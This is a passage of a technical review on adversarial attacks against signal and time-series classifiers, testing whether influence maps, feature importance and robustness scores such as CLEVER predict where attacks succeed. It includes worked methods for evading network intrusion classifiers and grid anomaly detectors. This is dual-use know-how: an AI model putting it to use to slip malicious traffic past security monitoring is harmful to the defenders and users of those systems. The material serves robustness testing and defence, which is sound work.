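With 0.1 per reading, the attacker needs 25 readings from the second channel to match the five raw ones. An attacker who can choose from both channels needs at least 18 readings to change the class: all 5 raw ones and 13 of the others. An attacker who can alter only a few readings should therefore start where the map is highest. The map is unnecessary if the attacker can alter every reading, because the signs of the gradient are enough.

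A tester comparing regions under an L-infinity budget should add up the raw influences in each region instead of looking for peaks. Here the sums are 2 for the raw channel and 4 for the second, which ranks them correctly. The sums are reliable only while the gradient stays roughly constant, which it may not do in a deep network.

### The two attacks in TSViz

Siddiqui and colleagues attacked both networks for which they had computed influence, using the basic iterative method with an epsilon of 0.1, a step of 0.0001 and 1,000 iterations. That step is the smallest that can reach the epsilon limit in 1,000 iterations, so the attack may have been weaker than the limit allowed.

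The first network, the classifier for pressure, temperature and torque, gave one anomalous sequence a 95.76 percent probability of being anomalous, and the attack reduced this to 35.55 percent. The attack lowered the main peak in the sequence, which is the kind of feature the influence maps had marked. The peak shrank little for such a large fall in probability, and Siddiqui and colleagues took this as a sign that the network is susceptible to adversarial noise.

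The attack would probably have lowered the peak even if the map had shown it to have little influence, because it changes every reading with a nonzero gradient by the same 0.0001 per iteration. The changes to the other 149 readings may have contributed a lot or almost nothing to the attack's effect. One could test this by restoring the peak to its original height, keeping all the other changes and classifying the sequence again.

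A second experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Siddiqui and colleagues started from random noise, to which the network assigned an anomaly probability of 8.34 percent, and used ordinary gradient descent to raise that probability to 99.88 percent over 1,000 iterations. The optimisation added isolated peaks and barely changed the pressure channel, where the training data contained no anomalies. Ordinary gradient descent moves readings in proportion to their gradients, so here the size of a change does reflect influence. But the experiment had no perturbation budget, and it started from noise instead of a real signal.

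The other network forecasts internet traffic from two channels, the traffic and its first derivative. Most of the network's filters responded much more strongly to the traffic than to the derivative, and the influence map made the derivative look unimportant. But the attack moved one forecast from −0.979 to −0.279 mainly by changing the derivative. When Siddiqui and colleagues optimised random noise to produce a chosen forecast, the derivative again changed the most.

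Many weak readings could explain the attack, as in the two-channel example. They explain the optimisation from noise less well, because ordinary gradient descent favours strong readings. The derivative probably had more influence on the forecast than the maps suggested. The maps may have understated it because many of them showed influence on individual filters, and the forecast may depend heavily on the few that use the derivative. Influence values are also unstable, because gradients change with the signal.

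This evidence is weak because it consists of only one attacked signal for each network, and one of the networks is not a classifier. The attack also treated the derivative as an independent channel, although the derivative is computed from the traffic.

Because of this last point, the derivative in the forecasting network could be much less vulnerable than the attack suggests, or more vulnerable. Suppose the 50 readings in the second channel of the earlier example are differences between neighbouring raw readings, and each raw reading may change by 0.1. If all the differences affect the margin in the same direction, the attacker can change their sum by at most 0.2, which lowers the margin by only 0.016 instead of 0.4. If their effects alternate in sign, a zigzag in the raw readings changes every difference by 0.2 and lowers the margin by 0.8. Both figures leave out the direct effect of the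 raw channel.

### Radar recordings and their padding

In *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability*, Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues (2021) looked for a connection between influence and vulnerability across many recordings. Their networks recognise six hand gestures, such as drumming or swiping left, from radar. Each recording has 50 frames, each an 80 by 126 pixel image showing the distance and speed of whatever reflected the radar. They padded shorter recordings to this length with copies of a median frame computed from the whole dataset.

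Ozbulak and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack and measured how much it changed each frame. They measured a frame's importance by replacing it with the median frame and recording the change in the correct class's logit. The frames that the attack changed most also tended to be the most important. Grad-CAM, a method that weights the outputs of a layer's filters by their gradients and adds them up, highlighted much the same frames. They conclude that adversarial attacks and interpretability are strongly connected.

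The choice of attack explains part of this result. Carlini-Wagner looks for a small L2 change, and the best L2 attack puts more of the change on influential readings, as in the two-channel example. An L-infinity attack could spread its changes much more evenly over the same recordings. The importance measure also can't detect any effect of padding, because padding frames are identical to the median frame that replaces them, so their importance is always zero.

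Another experiment in the same paper shows that padding can matter a great deal. Ozbulak and colleagues changed only the padding frames, leaving the gesture untouched. The table compares this with attacks on all frames. All the attacks used full access to the network and aimed for a particular wrong class. The sizes are medians, on pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Network | Attack | Success | L2 size | Largest change at a pixel |
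|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D convolutional | Basic iterative method | 100% | 0.79 | 0.003 |
| 3D convolutional | Carlini-Wagner | 97% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3D convolutional | Padding only | 84% | 3.34 | 0.012 |
| ResNeXt | Basic iterative method | 100% | 0.19 | 0.003 |
| ResNeXt | Carlini-Wagner | 99% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| ResNeXt | Padding only | 74% | 3.07 | 0.012 |

The padding attack succeeded most of the time, even though some recordings contain little or no padding. Its changes were about 7 and 18 times larger than Carlini-Wagner's in L2, which makes the padding look fairly safe. In L-infinity, they were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's on the first network and only slightly larger on the second. Fifteen padding frames contain about 151,000 pixels, so changing each by just 0.012 gives an L2 size of 4.7. As in the two-channel example, but on a much larger scale, many pixels that each have little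 influence together produce a wrong answer.

The padding is still not the easiest target, since the basic iterative method needed a change of only 0.003 per pixel when it could use every frame. Attacking the padding also requires access to the data after the padding step. No sensor records the padding frames, so a system could stop the attack by rewriting them just before classification. But a map showing no influence in the padding would be the wrong reason to exclude it from the threat model.

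### Importance and sensitivity in network traffic

The network-traffic classifier that Hartl and colleagues attacked makes a new prediction after every packet. It uses 15 features: the source and destination ports, the protocol, the packet's length and direction, the gap since the previous packet, and nine yes-or-no flags. Their attacker could only lengthen packets and the gaps between them, and could alter packets in only one direction, except in botnet and backdoor traffic. The Carlini-Wagner attack still disguised about 80 percent of the malicious flows.

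Hartl and colleagues then measured how important each feature was, using four methods:

1. The weights method adds up the network's weights along the paths from a feature to the output.
2. Random replacement, which they call input perturbation, swaps a feature's values for values drawn from the whole dataset and measures the fall in accuracy.
3. Feature dropout trains a network on samples in which each feature is missing with a probability of 1 in 15, then measures the accuracy without that feature. Extra inputs mark which features are missing, so that the network can distinguish a missing value from a real zero.
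4. Mutual information measures how much a feature's value reveals about the prediction.

The methods disagree considerably. The table gives the fall in accuracy for five features under the two methods that measure it.

| Feature | Random replacement | Feature dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 20.7 points | 0.1 points |
| Packet length | 16.5 points | 0.1 points |
| Destination port | 7.1 points | 2.5 points |
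| Source port | 6.0 points | 0.3 points |
| Gap between packets | 2.4 points | 0 points |

Packet length ranks second in importance among the 15 features under random replacement, and the gap between packets ranks tenth. Neither makes much difference under feature dropout. Hartl and colleagues conclude that an attacker can exploit even relatively unimportant features.

The conclusion that the gap and the length are unimportant depends on the method. A combined plot of all four methods appears to rank the features by average score. The gap ranks second and the length fourth on one dataset, while on the other the length ranks first and the gap third. The two features were therefore unimportant mainly in the sense that a network could learn to work without them.

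A network can often do without a feature because other features carry the same information. Hartl and colleagues found an extreme case in the protocol and the RST flag, which only one of the protocols uses. Leaving out both reduced accuracy 8.5 times as much as the sum of the reductions from leaving out each one alone. Replacing values at random avoids this problem but produces combinations that never occur in real traffic. Baer et al. (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, add that a classifier's biases may affect the results of such replacements.

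A feature can have no importance and still be dangerous, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier computes 0.6a + 0.4b from two features, a and b, and labels a flow malicious if the result is positive. In ordinary traffic, half of the flows are malicious, and both features are +1 in malicious flows and −1 in harmless ones.

| Feature | Accuracy lost after retraining without it | Accuracy lost with random values | Change that disguises a malicious flow |
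|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 50 points | More than 1.67 |
| b | 0 | 0 | More than 2.5 |

Neither accuracy test reveals a problem with b, because b is never below −1 in ordinary traffic. But an attacker who can set b to −2 makes the score 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and every malicious flow is classified as harmless.

Feature importance helps in deciding which features to keep, and for that purpose it makes sense to use the values found in real data. An attacker can often choose other values, which is one reason Hartl and colleagues argue for measuring feature sensitivity, meaning how far a change in a feature can move the prediction.

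Hartl and colleagues also argue that a fall in accuracy can hide how much control a feature gives the attacker. Suppose that varying one feature of a malicious flow leaves the network's probability of "malicious" at 50 percent for every value, while varying another makes the network certain of "malicious" for half of the values and certain of "harmless" for the rest. The average accuracy is 50 percent in both cases, but only the second feature gives the attacker a reliable way to get the flow through. Mutual information is 0 bits for the first feature and 1 bit for the second, so Hartl and colleagues propose it as a measure of sensitivity.

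Their argument for sensitivity seems right, but mutual information only partly addresses it. If the tester varies *b* over its ordinary values and keeps *a* fixed, the predicted class never changes, so the mutual information between *b* and the class is zero. A more direct measure is to attack one feature at a time, within a real attacker's limits, and record how far the margin falls. The published attacks changed lengths and gaps together, so their success rates don't show which was more vulnerable.

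Hartl and colleagues also found that, for most types of attack, the classifier became more confident over the first few packets and later ones hardly affected the prediction. To see what each packet contributed, they fixed the network's internal state after the preceding packets, varied one feature of the next packet and plotted the average prediction over many flows. In many cases the adversarial changes had moved packet lengths and the gaps between packets towards values that looked less malicious in these plots. In other cases the changes didn't match the plots, which they attribute to dependencies that such plots can't represent. Later packets may have had little influence partly because the classifier's confidence was already close to 100 percent.

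In *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) found similar disagreement between methods on network traffic, although they used tables of features instead of sequences. They compared the feature rankings from 66 pairs of configurations, where a configuration is a model combined with an explanation method. The average rank correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.31 across the four datasets (1 would mean identical rankings).

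They also tested whether explanations could locate the features that an attack had changed. LIME, which fits a simple model to a network's predictions on altered copies of an input, ranked a changed feature first only 6.4 percent of the time. A version that kept the altered copies consistent with network protocols did so 15.2 percent of the time. Even this version would therefore be a poor way to choose which features to protect.

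Some of the apparent vulnerability came from impossible inputs. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired the attacked records to follow the protocol rules, FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7 to 51.5 percent at an epsilon of 0.1. They left for future work any attacks that follow the rules from the start, which might well recover some of that drop.

*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in data on phishing websites, where the features with the largest gradients overlap with those whose importance scores shift most under attack. This is a weak counterexample because the paper gives different features as examples of the two groups, and a shift in an importance score is not the same as a wrong prediction.

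### Using a map to place the changes

A more practical test is to let a map choose where the attack makes its changes. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Handwriting using Salience-based Temporal Editing* does this for characters recorded as a series of pen positions. Adding noise to the positions makes the strokes visibly shaky, so the attack inserts and deletes points instead:

1. It computes a Grad-CAM score for every point, which shows how strongly that part of the stroke supports the correct class.
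2. It deletes the point with the highest score, leaving the two endpoints alone.
3. It finds the pair of neighbouring points with the lowest average score and inserts a new point halfway between them, so the total number of points stays the same.
4. It repeats these steps until the class changes or it reaches a maximum number of edits.

The study compared this placement with one based on the size of the loss gradient at each point, a measure close to input influence. The accuracies below are for the convolutional network used to generate the attacks. Distortion is the L2 distance between images of the original and edited characters.

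| Characters | Accuracy before attack | Accuracy, placed by gradient | Accuracy, placed by Grad-CAM | Distortion, gradient | Distortion, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.9% | 64.6% | 25.5% | 9.9 | 14.3 |
| Capitals | 98.1% | 50.1% | 15.0% | 9.8 | 11.7 |
| Lower-case letters | 97.1% | 53.9% | 18.4% | 9.5 | 11.7 |

Placing the edits by Grad-CAM reduced accuracy far more than placing them by gradient, but it also distorted the characters more. The study's explanation is that high Grad-CAM scores tend to lie next to each other, so the attack removes a whole stretch of a stroke, while large gradients are spread over the character. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right place from the effect of concentrating the edits. It also lacks a random baseline. A fairer test would include random points and random stretches of the same length, and compare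 accuracy at equal distortion.

The gradient's poor result is understandable, because an edit can make large changes to several readings at once. Take the readings 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15. Deleting the 3 and inserting 12.5 between the last two gives 0, 1, 6, 10, 12.5 and 15. The third, fourth and fifth readings have changed by 3, 4 and 2.5, because every reading between the two edits has moved one time step earlier. The gradient at the deleted point measures the effect of a small change to that point alone, so it is a poor guide to the effect of shifting several others.

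The edits also transferred well to other networks. On digits, edits made for the convolutional network reduced a transformer's accuracy to 68.8 percent, while none of the seven noise attacks in the comparison brought it below 83 percent. The study suggests that Grad-CAM finds structures that different architectures share. This is plausible, but larger distortions may also transfer better, and the noise attacks differed in kind from the edits.

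The attacker's choice of which readings to change should matter most when they can change only a few, and earlier results fit this. Choosing positions at random roughly halved the success rate of Ding and colleagues' attack, which changes at most 100 positions, but barely lowered the success rate of Gu and colleagues' shapelet attack, which concentrates on half of the signal.

Gu and colleagues also present a theorem that an attack on the shapelet raises the loss more than an equally large attack elsewhere. For small L2 changes, this holds only if the network's gradient is larger on the shapelet than off it. Shapelets come from the training data, not the network, so the gradient isn't guaranteed to be larger there.

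Forecasting attacks also target influential time steps. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes an earlier method that masks time steps to score their importance, then keeps its changes only at the highest-scoring ones. In *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025), an attack limited to 40 percent of the time steps needed larger changes at each step than an unrestricted attack to do similar damage to a forecast, and was slightly easier to detect.

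An attack's success can also depend on which explanation method chooses the inputs to change. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) ran PGD on 100 photographs, changing only the 5 percent of pixels that each method ranked highest. On one vision transformer, the attack succeeded 98.8 percent of the time with pixels chosen by integrated gradients and 85.2 percent with pixels chosen by the paper's own method, which looks for pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. On a second transformer, the figures were 71.8 and 56.5 percent. Pixels that are enough to support a prediction are therefore not always the best ones to attack. Measuring how much any of these methods helps would also require attacking random pixels.

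### Influential changes that are easy to notice

An influential reading may also be a bad target because it is monitored. *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) makes this argument about power grids, where anomaly detectors check whether measurements keep their usual relationships to each other. Changing an important measurement may break one of these relationships and raise an alarm, while changing a less important one may still do damage and be less likely to raise an alarm. In the two-channel example, a detector that flagged any change above 0.05 in the raw channel would limit the damage there to 0.1, whatever the map showed.

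An expert's opinion about which parts of a signal matter is also not a safe guide to where an attack will succeed. Three cardiologists gave altered heart traces the same labels as the originals. *ECGadv* suggested that this was because most of the changes fell in the valleys of the waves, while the cardiologists were looking at the intervals between peaks. If so, the network was vulnerable in places that experts hardly use.

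A tester can check an influence map by attacking different regions of the same signals. The tester first divides each signal's margin by the sum of the raw influences in a region, which predicts the epsilon needed to change the class there. In the two-channel example, this gives 0.15 for the raw channel and 0.075 for the second. The tester then runs PGD with changes allowed only in the region that the map highlights, only in a random region of the same size, and only in the rest of the signal, and records the smallest epsilon that works in each. If the highlighted region needs at least as large an epsilon as the random one, the map does not show which readings are vulnerable. If the predicted values are far from the measured ones, the gradient probably changes too much within the budget for any map based on it to be reliable.

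## Do influence measures show which signals and models are fragile?

A tester can divide the margin by the summed influences for a whole signal as well as for one region. The result estimates the smallest change that would flip the class, so the tester can compare signals or entire models before running any attack.

### Estimating the distance to an error

Let g_j be the slope of the margin with respect to reading j. If each reading j changes by a small amount δ_j, the margin changes by about

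g_1 · δ_1 + g_2 · δ_2 + … + g_n · δ_n

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the strongest attack takes ε · |g_j| off the margin at each reading, so the margin reaches zero when

ε = margin / (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_n|)

In the linear model with 100 readings and weights of ±0.05, the margin is 0.4 and the absolute slopes add up to 5. Dividing the margin by this sum gives 0.08, which is why a budget of 0.1 was enough to change the class. The result is exact because the model is linear. For an L2 budget, the margin is divided by the L2 norm of the gradient instead.

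With more than two classes, the tester must repeat the division for every wrong class and keep the smallest result. Take logits of 3, 2 and 1, where the first class is correct. If the absolute slopes of the gap between the first and second logits add up to 4, the second class is 1/4 = 0.25 away. If those of the gap between the first and third logits add up to 20, the third class is 2/20 = 0.10 away, and a tester who checked only the runner-up would miss the closer class. The method needs one gradient per wrong class, which takes little compute with three classes.

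An influence map rescaled to run from 0 to 1 can't replace the raw slopes, because multiplying every slope by ten leaves the map unchanged. The map also omits the margin. If the slopes are −0.8, 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1, their absolute values sum to 1.6, and with a margin of 0.32 the estimated distance is 0.32/1.6 = 0.2. With slopes ten times larger and the same margin, it is 0.02.

### When the estimate fails

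The estimate assumes that the slopes stay the same up to the decision boundary. In the two-reading example from the gradient attacks, the margin at the start is 0.14 and the absolute slopes are 1 and 0.1, so the estimate is 0.14/1.1 = 0.127. This is too large, because the slopes grow steeper toward the boundary and a change of 0.071 is enough to flip the class. If the slopes grew flatter, the estimate would be too small.

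Many networks consist of linear pieces, because their ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) are either on or off. The L2 version of the estimate is exact if the signal's piece extends to the boundary. *Enhance CNN Robustness Against Noises for Classification of 12-Lead ECG* (2020) uses the same approximation for heart traces, assuming that noise doesn't switch many units on or off. This assumption is plausible for very small changes, but the path to an adversarial example can cross many pieces, as the test on image networks showed.

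Saturation makes influence vanish for confident predictions, and it also makes fragile signals look safe. For a two-class signal with p = 0.9999, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is about 540 times too large if it is computed from the class probabilities instead of the logits. Using logits doesn't help if units inside the network have saturated, because their near-zero slopes also shrink the gradient of the margin.

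### Why the FI measure reflects confidence

If a two-class model gives the true class probability p and the objective is cross-entropy, −log p, the model's FI measure is (1 − p)/p. To derive this, let z be the margin and s the rate at which some perturbation changes z.

1. The log-probability of the true class changes at a rate of (1 − p)s, so the squared rate for the objective is (1 − p)²s².
2. The log-probability of the other class changes at a rate of −ps. The Fisher information averages the squared rates, weighted by the probabilities, which gives p(1 − p)²s² + (1 − p)p²s² = p(1 − p)s².
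3. Dividing the first result by the second gives (1 − p)/p.

Unless the rate s is zero, it drops out, and FI depends only on the model's confidence. FI equals e^(−z), so it depends on the numerator of the distance estimate but not on the denominator.

The table shows how this can reverse a ranking.

| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true class | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Margin | 2.20 | 0.85 |
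| Sum of absolute slopes | 22 | 4.25 |
| FI | 0.11 | 0.43 |
| Estimated distance | 0.10 | 0.20 |

B looks about four times as fragile as A by FI. But A's margin falls so steeply that a change half as large as the one needed to flip B's class should flip A's. An attack with a perturbation budget of 0.15 would probably flip A's class but not B's.

Comparing models by FI is even riskier. Doubling the weights and biases of a network's last layer would double every logit. Every signal would keep its class and its distance from the boundary, because the margins and slopes would both double. But for signal A, p would rise from 0.9 to 0.988 and FI would fall from 0.11 to 0.012. A lower FI may mean only that a network is more confident, which weakens Shu and Zhu's case for preferring DenseNet121 to ResNet50.

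Another of their results fits this explanation. They computed FI for small changes to all of a network's weights and found a pattern very similar to the one for changes to the input. They took this as evidence that DenseNet121 is also less sensitive to changes in its weights. However, the algebra is the same whether the perturbation changes the input or the weights, so two measurements of confidence would look alike anyway.

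With more classes, FI for a complete signal is usually still (1 − p)/p. If the perturbation covers only part of the signal, FI can be lower but never higher. The next table gives three single readings in a model with class probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, where the first class is correct.

| Reading | Slopes of the three logits | Influence on the margin | FI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
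| Second | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Third | 0, 1, −3 | 1 | 0 |

All three readings have the same influence on the margin, and changing any one of them by 0.7 in the right direction flips the class. The third reading has an FI of zero because a tiny change to it only moves probability from the third class to the second and leaves the first unchanged. If all the slopes were multiplied by 100, a far smaller change in any reading would flip the class, but every FI value would stay the same. So with several classes, an FI map shows how much of a reading's effect involves the true class, but not how large the effect is.

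### Saliency maps that resemble the input

The best evidence for the distance estimate comes from images. In *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) trained 16 networks on handwritten digits and fine-tuned seven copies of a ResNet50 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Each network had a different penalty on the size of its loss gradient, which made some networks more robust than others. They ran three attacks, including Carlini-Wagner, on 1,000 images per network.

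On both digits and photographs, the L2 distance estimate for individual images correlated closely with the distance the Carlini-Wagner attack found, so the estimate worked reasonably well even on a deep network with many linear pieces. But every network was trained with some gradient penalty, which may have made it closer to linear than an ordinary network. The attack also used the same gradients as the estimate.

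Their main interest was a different measure, called alignment. Robust image networks tend to have saliency maps that look like the image, and Etmann and colleagues wanted to know why. They define alignment as

alignment = |x · g| / (L2 norm of g)

where x is the input and g is the gradient of the predicted class's logit, with its signs kept. For a linear two-class model without a constant term, alignment is exactly the L2 distance to the boundary. For example, take the readings 3 and 4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the score is 5 and both the alignment and the distance are 5. With weights of 1 and 0, both are 3.

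Adding a constant to the score breaks the connection between alignment and distance. If the first model subtracts 4 from its score, the score and the distance both drop to 1, but the alignment stays at 5. In a ReLU network, each logit is x · g plus a term from the biases in all the layers. That term changes whenever the input crosses into another linear piece, so it can differ from image to image. There is also an error because the saliency map uses the logit of one class, while the distance depends on the difference between two logits.

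Networks with higher median robustness also had higher median alignment on both datasets, though on digits alignment levelled off in the most robust networks. Across individual images, alignment and robustness were highly correlated in a digit network but showed no visible correlation on ImageNet. Alignment may therefore help compare networks trained in the same way, but it is a poor guide to which photographs are fragile.

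Etmann and colleagues traced the difference to how linear the networks were. As the ImageNet networks became more robust, alignment's share of their bound on the estimated distance rose from under 0.55 to almost 0.85. The penalty apparently made these networks behave more like the simple linear model. On digits the opposite happened because the constant terms grew in the most robust networks. Alignment stopped rising at about the same point.

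The comparison between networks is also weaker than it looks, because the networks within each dataset differed mainly in the strength of one penalty. Any other quantity that the penalty changes would also correlate with robustness, even if it could not predict the robustness of a network trained by another method.

Alignment also has a problem with signals, because it depends on where the scale puts zero. For temperatures of 20 and 22 degrees Celsius and weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the alignment is 29.6. In kelvin the readings are 293 and 295, and the alignment is 411.8. But the model is just as robust as before if its constant is adjusted so that it gives the same answers.

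Normalising each window makes this worse. Multiplying a whole recording x by 1.01 has no effect after z-normalisation, so the output has no slope in the direction of x, and x · g is zero. Every recording therefore has an alignment of exactly zero in signal space, however robust the classifier is. A tester could compute alignment on the normalised values instead, but the result would no longer refer to changes that a sensor or an attacker can make.

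### Penalties on the gradient

The penalty in these experiments adds λ times the squared L2 norm of the loss gradient to the usual loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. It tends to make networks more robust, but a small loss gradient is not in itself evidence of robustness. For signal A, the absolute slopes of the loss add up to (1 − 0.9) × 22 = 2.2. Doubling all the logits reduces this sum to 0.54 without moving the boundary.

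A penalty designed for heart traces comes closer to the distance estimate. *Improve robustness of DNN for ECG signal classification* (2020) describes a ratio of noise to signal:

(sum of the absolute slopes of a logit × largest noise) / |logit|

The penalty adds up this ratio over the classes and takes the logarithm of one plus the total. Each ratio is the noise level divided by the estimated distance, except that it uses a single logit instead of the margin. With the margins in the table and noise of 0.05, the ratio is 0.5 for signal A and 0.25 for signal B. It reaches 1 when the noise is, by this estimate, just large enough to flip the class.

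The ratios use single logits, so adding the same number to every logit changes the ratios but not the predictions. The rest of the training loss largely prevents such shifts by pulling each logit towards a fixed target. The 12-lead study applies the penalty only to traces that the network classifies correctly, and only from the eleventh pass through the training data, because adding it earlier can stop training from converging.

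*A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) scores networks trained with this penalty by their average accuracy over a range of noise levels. This is a sensible way to compare networks because it doesn't depend on one choice of epsilon. But even a large improvement in this score wouldn't show that the ratio can identify the most fragile traces, since training could make all the traces more robust even if the ratio were a poor way to rank them.

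### CLEVER and the steepest slope nearby

One cautious approach, when we don't know how the slopes change on the way to the boundary, is to assume that the margin shrinks at the fastest possible rate. The local Lipschitz constant is the fastest rate at which the margin can change within a radius R of the signal. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a distance below which no attack can succeed, as long as that distance is no larger than R. For an L-infinity budget, the constant is the largest sum of absolute slopes in the region.

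In the two-reading example with R = 0.1, the sum is largest at (−0.1, −0.1), where it is 2.5 + 1.6 = 4.1. The guaranteed distance is therefore 0.14/4.1 = 0.034. This bound is safe but pessimistic, because an attack on this signal never passes through the steepest point.

For a deep network, nobody can search the whole region. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed to estimate the constant by sampling, and called the resulting score CLEVER:

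1. Draw 1,024 random points within R of the input, and compute the size of the gradient at each.
2. Keep the largest value, and repeat the procedure 500 times.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a highest possible value, to the 500 maxima.
4. Use that highest value as the Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by it. If the result is larger than R, report R.

This takes about half a million gradients for each wrong class, compared with one for the simple estimate. The table compares average L2 scores with the average distance that the Carlini-Wagner attack needed, for networks trained on digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR). A bounded unit's output has an upper limit.

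| Network | Attack, digits | CLEVER, digits | Attack, photographs | CLEVER, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 1.113 | 0.819 | 0.253 | 0.219 |
| Convolutional | 1.500 | 0.721 | 0.195 | 0.072 |
| Convolutional, distilled | 1.548 | 0.865 | 0.285 | 0.130 |
| Convolutional, bounded units | 1.337 | 0.833 | 0.159 | 0.045 |

The average CLEVER scores are all below the attack distances, as they should be. On photographs, the network with bounded units is the most fragile by both measures, but the most robust network differs between them. On digits, the network with one hidden layer is the most fragile under the attack, while the plain convolutional network has the lowest CLEVER score. Four networks per dataset are too few to say how well the score ranks models in general.

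The gap between CLEVER scores and the distances found by attacks was much larger in L-infinity, the more common norm in work on signals. The smallest distances an iterative attack found were between 3 and 13 times as large as the CLEVER scores. Either much better attacks exist or the scores are far too low, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

CLEVER also isn't a guaranteed lower bound on the distance an attack needs to succeed. On a larger network, Inception-v3, the L2 score was higher than the distance of a successful attack for 15 to 25 percent of the photographs, depending on the target class. For the other two large networks, this happened for at most 4 percent.

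Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that CLEVER only estimates a robustness bound, so its result can't be treated as a guarantee. He considered a network that first rounds its input to one of 255 levels per unit. Rounding masks the gradient, which undermines CLEVER as it does PGD: random sampling finds no slope, so the network appears extremely robust. A function with jumps has no Lipschitz constant, but replacing each jump with a very narrow ramp creates the same problem, because random points rarely land on a ramp. Goodfellow added that saturated units can have this effect unintentionally, and that CLEVER's output doesn't indicate when this happens.

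Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reply in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the CLEVER score uses logits and samples many points, which avoids some forms of saturation. To handle rounding, they compute the gradient as if the rounding step passed it through unchanged. On a DenseNet121, the average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding and 0.102 with coarse rounding, so the rounding defence no longer looked like an improvement.

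This answers the objection about rounding when the tester knows about the rounding, but not the objection about silent failures, since a tester who doesn't know that some units have saturated has no reason to correct for it. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) suggests measuring how much a network hides useful gradients, instead of waiting for someone to design a stronger attack. A reliable measure of this would make all gradient-based scores easier to trust.

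The reply also includes a second-order score, which combines the slope at the signal with the greatest curvature nearby. In the two-reading example, this score is 0.067, close to the true 0.071. It did less well on a real network. For photographs attacked towards their least likely class, the ordinary score averaged 0.057 and the second-order score 0.051, while the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 0.310. The second-order score also requires a network with smooth units, so it can't be used on ReLU networks.

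*Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) implements CLEVER, and the survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still describes it among the methods for estimating Lipschitz constants. The experiments described here all used images, and there seems to be little comparable work on signals. Signals could be easier to handle than images because their classifiers are often smaller, or harder because recurrent networks multiply many values together and may compute functions that curve more.

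### Stable explanations and robust decisions

A classifier can have a stable influence map, one that barely changes when a little noise is added to the signal, without being robust. The stability of a gradient map depends on how quickly the slopes change, while the distance to an error depends on the margin and on how steep the slopes are. The linear model with 100 readings has the same slopes for every signal, so its map is perfectly stable, yet a change of just over 0.08 at each reading causes an error.

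Löffler and colleagues measured the stability of maps on time series by adding small random changes to each signal and recording the largest change in the map. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad were among the least stable of the nine methods, while Grad-CAM was fairly stable. These differences can't come from the robustness of the networks, since the methods explained the same ones. They recommend studying the robustness of the map and the model together, especially when the model is fragile.

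In *Explanation Space*, Rezaei and Liu (2024) added random noise whose standard deviation was 1 percent of the input's, and measured how much the predicted class's probability and the influence map changed. They repeated the test with the signal converted to other forms, such as its frequencies or the differences between neighbouring readings, without changing the network. On heart traces from the ECG5000 dataset, a ResNet's predictions were most stable when the noise was added to the original readings. But its gradient map changed almost three times as much with that noise as with noise in the frequencies.

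Their figures also give some support to the intuitive view. InceptionTime's predictions changed less than the ResNet's when noise affected the original readings of ECG5000, FordA, GunPoint and a set of spoken digits, and so did its gradient maps. The difference for the spoken digits was tiny, 23.7 against 24.3 on their scale. A comparison of two architectures is very little evidence, and small random noise is a much weaker test than an attack.

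Maps can also change when the signal stays the same. *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Balestra, Li and Müller, 2023) placed the same signal at the start, middle or end of a longer window filled with random noise, and compared how the maps ranked the signal's readings. The comparison used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. With integrated gradients, the average over five datasets ranged from 0.05 to 0.19 for a temporal convolutional network and from 0.03 to 0.32 for a transformer. This would be a serious problem for a classifier that runs on a sliding window, because the explanation of one event could change completely as the window moves.

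The LSTM seemed much better, with averages from 0.77 to 0.95. But Balestra and colleagues found that its maps tended to give most of the importance to the last time steps, wherever the signal was, so consistent maps may only reflect this bias. In their "robustness" test, they swapped channels and retrained the network, so the results don't apply to adversarial noise.

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a stable explanation is a misleading sign that a time-series classifier's decision is robust.

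### Testing a measure on one's own classifier

With so little evidence from signals, a tester who wants to rely on one of these measures should check it on the classifier in question. This takes a few hundred correctly classified test signals and works as follows:

1. Find the smallest successful perturbation of each signal. Run PGD on the margin with several restarts, and home in on the epsilon by halving. If 0.2 works and 0.1 doesn't, try 0.15 next. Six halvings of a range of 0.4 leave an uncertainty of about 0.006.
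2. Compute each measure on the unaltered signals, in the same units as the attack. Include the probability of the true class as a baseline.
3. Rank the signals by smallest perturbation and by each measure, then calculate Spearman's correlation between the rankings. Signals that no attack broke share the highest rank.

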